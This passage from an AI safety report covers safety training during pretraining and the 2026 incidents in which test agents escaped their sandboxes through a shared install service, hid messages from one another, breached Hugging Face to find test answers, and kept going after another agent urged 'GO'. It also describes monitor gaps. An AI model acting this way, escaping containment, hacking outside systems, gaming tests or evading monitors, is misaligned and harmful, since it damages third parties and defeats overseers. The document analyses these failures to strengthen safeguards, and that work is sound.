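The best starting point depended on how the researchers generated text from the models. With the standard method, which picks each token at random from the few most likely, the models that switched at 20 or 60 per cent were safest straight after pretraining, and the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that switched at 20 per cent did best.

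The other method, SafeBeam, uses the warning tags. It generates several continuations at once and, at each step, discards the half most likely to lead to a tag. With this method, starting safety training at the beginning worked best at every stage of training. The researchers hypothesize that a model needs long practice to associate the tag with harmful text, and that rewritten text and refusals may work better once it has a general grasp of language.

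The advantage of an early start with SafeBeam did not extend to prompts designed to break each model's safeguards. Against these, SafeBeam held up better with a start 20 or 60 per cent of the way through training than with one at the beginning.

Models that started seeing safety material earlier also saw more of it in total. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more material did not consistently produce safer models, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation. It could still explain part of the pattern. The starting point had little effect on general ability, with average scores on seven standard tests between 35.6 and 37.2 per cent.

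Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, varied the timing of safety training while keeping its amount constant. They tried to suppress knowledge, again using medicine as the stand-in. They first removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20 per cent of the text. They then used the most medical quarter of those documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step designed to make the model worse at predicting these examples.

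The method depends on the *gradient*, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest. In simplified form, with *η* as the size of an ordinary step and *c* as the strength of suppression:

- ordinary step: new weights = old weights − *η* × gradient of the loss on ordinary text
- suppression step: new weights = old weights + *cη* × gradient of the loss on medical text

The minus sign lowers the loss and the plus sign raises it. In the main experiments, *c* was 3 for the largest model and 5 for the others. The ordinary steps in between repair much of the accidental damage to other subjects, though some damage to biology remained.

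Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical research text. They counted how many tokens it needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For their largest models, with 1.03 billion parameters, the totals were:

- 0.10 million tokens after document filtering alone
- 0.15 million after filtering and a post-training method for removing knowledge
- 0.23 million after token filtering
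- 2.09 million after filtering with suppression during pretraining

Suppression therefore increased the amount of fine-tuning required about twentyfold, compared with threefold in the smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million English words, is only about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data. Anyone with the right text and modest equipment could do that much fine-tuning.

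The total is also far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things, so methods can be compared fairly only within each study. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a much larger model could answer questions about particular facts, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicted medical writing. A model can probably improve quickly at this kind of prediction by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, before it learns many facts.

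In a separate comparison, they started suppression at three different points and shortened the intervals for later starts, so that every model received the same number of suppression steps. The table shows how many times as much fine-tuning each model needed as one with filtering alone:

| Parameters | Start at 0% | Start at 20% | Start at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.05 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
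| 224 million | 4.07 | 6.11 | 6.78 |
| 521 million | 13.53 | Not reported | 16.01 |

The latest start gave the most resistance at every model size, but it also did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine. At 521 million parameters, starting at the beginning gave about 85 per cent as much resistance as the latest start and preserved biology better, so the early start was becoming a good compromise.

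Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in pretraining a model has not yet separated medicine from related subjects, so suppression at that stage disturbs all of them. Larger models may separate the subjects sooner. If this explanation is right, the best time to start suppression depends on what the model has already learned, and a developer could not choose it by a fixed schedule alone. However, they did not compare starting times in the largest model, and they pretrained each model only once.

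### What models read about AI

Web text includes a great deal about AI, from science fiction to technical papers on how AI systems might deceive people. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this text will learn to predict that AI systems misbehave, and will then misbehave itself when it acts as an AI assistant. They call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where "misalignment" means pursuing aims that conflict with what a system's developers or users want.

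Tice and colleagues tested the idea with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, replacing about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, written by other models. The AI systems in these documents faced tempting situations, and behaved badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

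The researchers then described a situation to each model and asked it to choose between two actions. One question, for example, asked whether to give a successor system the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. Some questions closely matched the synthetic documents, while others came from textbook material that the documents had not covered. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates before post-training:

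| Pretraining text | Matching questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, unlike in Maini and colleagues' experiment, but examples of good behavior helped much more. Many of those examples showed an AI system considering a bad action and rejecting it, so the training data still showed what misconduct looked like.

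The difference remained after post-training. Given a standard instruction to behave well, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model with ordinary pretraining. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier to correct later, which would complicate the idea that a model simply copies its training text.

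Again, starting early made only a small difference. The team took the model with ordinary pretraining and added good examples only in about the last 1 per cent of its training, using about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model trained on such examples throughout. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from an existing model without paying to repeat pretraining.

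This counts against the strongest version of the "model raising" argument, that values must be present from the first token. It still supports the weaker claim that developers should not leave everything to post-training.

The safeguard slightly lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability, by 2 to 4 percentage points. The good examples also gave no protection against *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in many other situations. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools, which these models were too weak to attempt.

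### From small models to commercial ones

All these models were far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Pretraining is too expensive for most research groups to repeat many times, so the researchers used small models and stand-in subjects such as medicine. Nobody has yet shown publicly that the same effects hold for a leading model after months of commercial post-training.

Filtering and suppression could work better or worse in larger models. Both became more effective as the experimental models grew. However, larger models may learn more from the few dangerous passages that a filter misses, and a capable model with a search tool can look up what it was never taught.

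Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading laboratories already use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, by what method or how it had checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a company's filter resembles the careful ones in these experiments or a simple list of banned words.

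The economic case for filtering training data early is strong for an open-weight model, because filtering costs little compared with training and the developer cannot retrofit copies that other people have already downloaded. The loss of useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind may be a bigger drawback than the expense. For example, a model trained without information about how viruses spread is less helpful to someone developing a vaccine.

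A company that keeps its weights private may be able to avoid much of this loss. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could train a model without the dangerous material and keep that material in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. This would make use of the model's ability to work with information it was never trained on, which weakens filtering as a safeguard for open models.

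## Safeguards for AI agents before and after the incidents of 2026

A company that keeps its model's weights private can build safeguards into the model and also control it from outside, for example by cutting off its internet access and monitoring what it does. These outside controls matter more now that companies build *agents*, models that carry out long tasks by running software and using other tools. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have caught the agents, but it had not applied those safeguards to this kind of internal test.

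### Promises tied to capability

In July 2023, OpenAI and other leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. At that time, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that approved releases of their most capable models. OpenAI explained that October that the board focused on whether to release a model and did not decide whether to train one.

Anthropic published a more detailed policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Under both, the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and promises certain protections once a model reaches a set level of ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that such policies also set conditions for halting development or deployment if the protections are inadequate.

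This is a sensible response to the information problem in Collingridge's dilemma, because a company does not have to predict when a danger will arrive as long as its tests detect the danger in time.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two levels of capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. But a company finds out which level a model has reached by testing it, and the tests may themselves be dangerous.

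In its original policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not provide adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful rival takes its place. But a company is also most tempted to skimp on safeguards when its competitors are close, which is when the new policy no longer requires a pause.

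### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a popular site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of hacking ability. Most of the agents were running a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI had put the agents in sandboxes intended to keep them separate and offline. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, which had internet access. Flaws in the service let the agents leave messages there for one another and reach the internet. The agents then searched outside systems for the answers to the test.

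Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and into a few accounts on other services. OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected.

Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (about 22 per cent), but those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up on a task they couldn't do. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded some elaborate cheating, which may have made this behaviour more likely. A few agents declined to join the attack. Another stopped because the attack seemed unauthorised, then continued when a different agent wrote "GO".

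Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On July 5, security staff began investigating an outage in the shared service, but those leading the investigation did not know how significant the messages were. They repaired the service and testing resumed. An engineer's warning was similarly lost before the Three Mile Island accident.

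Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report in August, alongside a 91-page analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to 13. The evidence of what the company knew in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

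On July 30, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its models had breached three organisations during security tests. Some of the breaches happened as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. The boundary around the tests failed because people had set the tests up incorrectly. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

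### Safeguards left switched off

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking, so that it could measure the models' full ability.

Running a test without the normal safeguards is reasonable if something else will stop an accident. When engineers switched off the cooling at the EBR-II reactor in 1986, they bypassed its normal shutdown system but kept a special one ready. OpenAI relied mainly on the sandboxes. It had software that monitored models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out as they work, but used it only on many training runs and most internal coding, not on these tests.

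OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, and the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The company also replayed the July records through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this replay the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

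The replay probably overstates how well the system works, since OpenAI had studied the incident while improving its monitoring. A fairer test came in September, when a model in training used a network configuration error to reach the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later.

| Safeguard | Before the breach | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
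| Isolation | Sandboxes sharing a service that could reach the internet | No live internet access in training of the most advanced models |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests | All training and tests with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so |
| Stopping a run | No clear rule on when to escalate a warning | For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |

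Most of the right-hand column extends or tightens something OpenAI already had. The main failure was in deciding where to use safeguards. The company had assumed that internal work needed fewer of them than a public product did.

### Pauses and new controls

Much of the training that OpenAI paused was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The main responses by the two companies were:

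- **August 7:** OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, its next model, until that work met stricter security rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking.
- **August 18:** OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold.
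- **September 12:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this. OpenAI pledged to do the same.
- **September 20:** After the network error, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).
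- **November 18:** OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model must now pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. The company had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.
- **November 30:** Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports.

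OpenAI has also built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. The control is built into the computers that run the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own off switch.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. This is a substantial expense, but OpenAI ended up paying it anyway, on top of the pauses, the investigation and months of rebuilding. Monitoring earlier would probably have been cheaper, though OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check.

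The outside reviews also have limits. In October METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### How a safety case works

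On September 28, OpenAI said that companies should have to document the safety of an advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the documentation would ideally be a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In a safety case, the developer states a main claim about safety, divides it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports it. A reviewer can then look for the weakest part of the argument.

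A safety case for a training run might claim that its agents will not damage outside systems. For damage to happen, three things would have to go wrong:

1. An agent attempts something harmful despite its training.
2. The isolation fails.
3. Monitoring does not stop the agent in time.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the evidence puts the chance of each failure at one in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is:

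0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million

The safety figure for newer nuclear weapons comes from a similar multiplication and also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. But an agent clever enough to escape its sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If monitoring fails half the time when isolation has failed, the chance that all the safeguards fail rises to 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 20,000, which is 50 times higher than if the failures were independent. This concern is realistic because one of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

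Under OpenAI's guidelines, a colleague outside the original team also looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, according to 卜's Chinese summary, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then read the report, and any of them can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

These rules resemble the independent fault-finding that the 1990 panel on nuclear weapons asked for, except that OpenAI's own executives hold the veto.

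### What critics say of AI safety cases

Engineers in other industries start a safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues complain that most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers can point to the design decisions that made a crash unlikely, not just to tests in which the plane didn't crash.

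Critics call a safety case *paper safety* when it merely approves what somebody has already decided to do. For example, a British Nimrod military patrol plane had a recent safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe.

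Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticizes safety cases for a different reason. He thinks they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence about risk. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, though they agree that many safety cases for AI fall short of this.

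OpenAI's proposal answers part of the criticism, because it requires an argument before training continues. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Feakins and colleagues warn against dividing a safety case by stage. A decision about pretraining data, for example, may affect how easily people can monitor the finished model. OpenAI's stage-by-stage reviews in November covered more of the process. The company admits it cannot yet make these arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, partly because each more capable model can behave unexpectedly.

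### What the law requires, and when

The main laws in Europe and the United States require companies to assess an advanced model's risks before release and to report serious incidents afterwards. They do not require a regulator's approval for release.

| Law | Before release | After an incident | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary code of practice | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report on the model to the EU's AI Office | Report within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | In force |
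| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of risk assessments | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Adopt and publish a safety plan | Report within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

OpenAI also supports a comparable Illinois measure, SB 315. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, reports that in June the company wanted a similar national framework. OpenAI proposed that a federal agency test the most capable models and recommend protections, but not approve or block their release.

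The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Donald Trump on September 29, is weaker because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

Most of these duties apply when a company releases a model, but the agents in the July breach were still being tested. The laws also cover some internal risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its European and Californian duties, applies to internal use in some cases where a model might evade oversight. California also requires regular summaries of risks from internal use. But its definition of a reportable incident mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic danger, so a breach that only exposes data may not qualify.

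In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for companies to be required to promptly notify any organisation whose security a model breaches during development. He also calls for mandatory national safety rules.

On November 30, Amodei went further and proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and a power to block the training or deployment of models whose abilities outpace their safeguards. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait of its own. Some critics think this is too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar,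 who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

### Copying nuclear power

Several people have suggested that AI companies copy INPO, the body that American utilities founded after Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants. David Victor, who sits on its advisory board, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September that self-regulation worked because the nuclear industry supplied its own best experts. He thinks Amodei's idea of embedded evaluators is similar but not independent enough. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, likewise calls AI companies hostages of one another, because a reckless firm pressures the rest to follow.

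The conditions are less favourable for AI. Most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. AI companies compete for the same customers, and Victor expects few of them to lend their key staff to an inspectorate. INPO also had a regulator behind it that could close a plant. Victor thinks the American government can no longer credibly threaten AI companies in this way.

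Licensing would supply that threat. An American reactor needs a licence before it can operate, so its owner has to make the case for safety first. A similar rule for AI would need a dependable way to decide which models it covers. On November 30 OpenAI suggested basing capability limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = *e*^(average loss)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave each a probability of 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's numbers. A regulator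 that relied on perplexity alone could easily license the wrong models.

Licensing is no guarantee of good timing either. American regulators licensed large reactors before anyone had tested emergency cooling at full scale.

### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons say that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also harder to detect, and private companies develop much of it. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful, because people can learn even from nuclear policies that clearly would not work for AI, and the ambitious plans of 1946 make it easier to discuss ambitious plans now.

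This is a fair defence of studying the history, but it sets a low standard, because almost any comparison will meet it if both similarities and differences count as lessons. The more useful works make specific claims that people can check. Toby Ord, for example, looked at how quickly secrets leaked from the Manhattan Project and concluded that developers should not leave safety research until just before they build powerful AI. Even with strict security, rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for it. Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart supports this.

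In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. She finds one of them partly helpful, since an American president and the head of an AI company can each make decisions alone that could harm millions of people. But a president who orders a nuclear launch causes the harm directly, whereas most of the harm from a released model comes later, when other people misuse it.

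The July breach was closer to a reactor accident than to a weapon launch, in that nobody ordered it and no outsider misused the model. The history of reactors is therefore probably a better guide to such incidents than the Manhattan Project.

### Is this still early?

There is a good case that it is still early enough to build safety into AI agents. The known breaches exposed data and cost money, but there are no reports that they killed anyone. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot". AI companies also replace their models every few months, which gives them frequent chances to build in new safeguards, while a reactor may run for decades. OpenAI restructured its research systems within a few months of the breach, whereas Sandia's engineers needed about sixteen years to get the older nuclear missile off alert.

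The opposing case is that people had long known about this danger. Wiener described in 1960 how a machine could pursue a badly chosen goal too fast for anyone to stop it, and OpenAI staff saw the behaviour itself in May. The technology is also moving faster. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Victor doubts that the incidents so far are serious enough to produce real self-regulation, and he expects it to become harder as more companies reach the same level.

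Both sides can be right because the new controls, like the refrigerator rule of 1958, were late in one respect and early in another. They came too late for Hugging Face but in time for models that OpenAI has not yet trained. They don't affect models that other developers have already released. OpenAI expects open-weight models, whose copies nobody can recall, to reach similar hacking ability soon.
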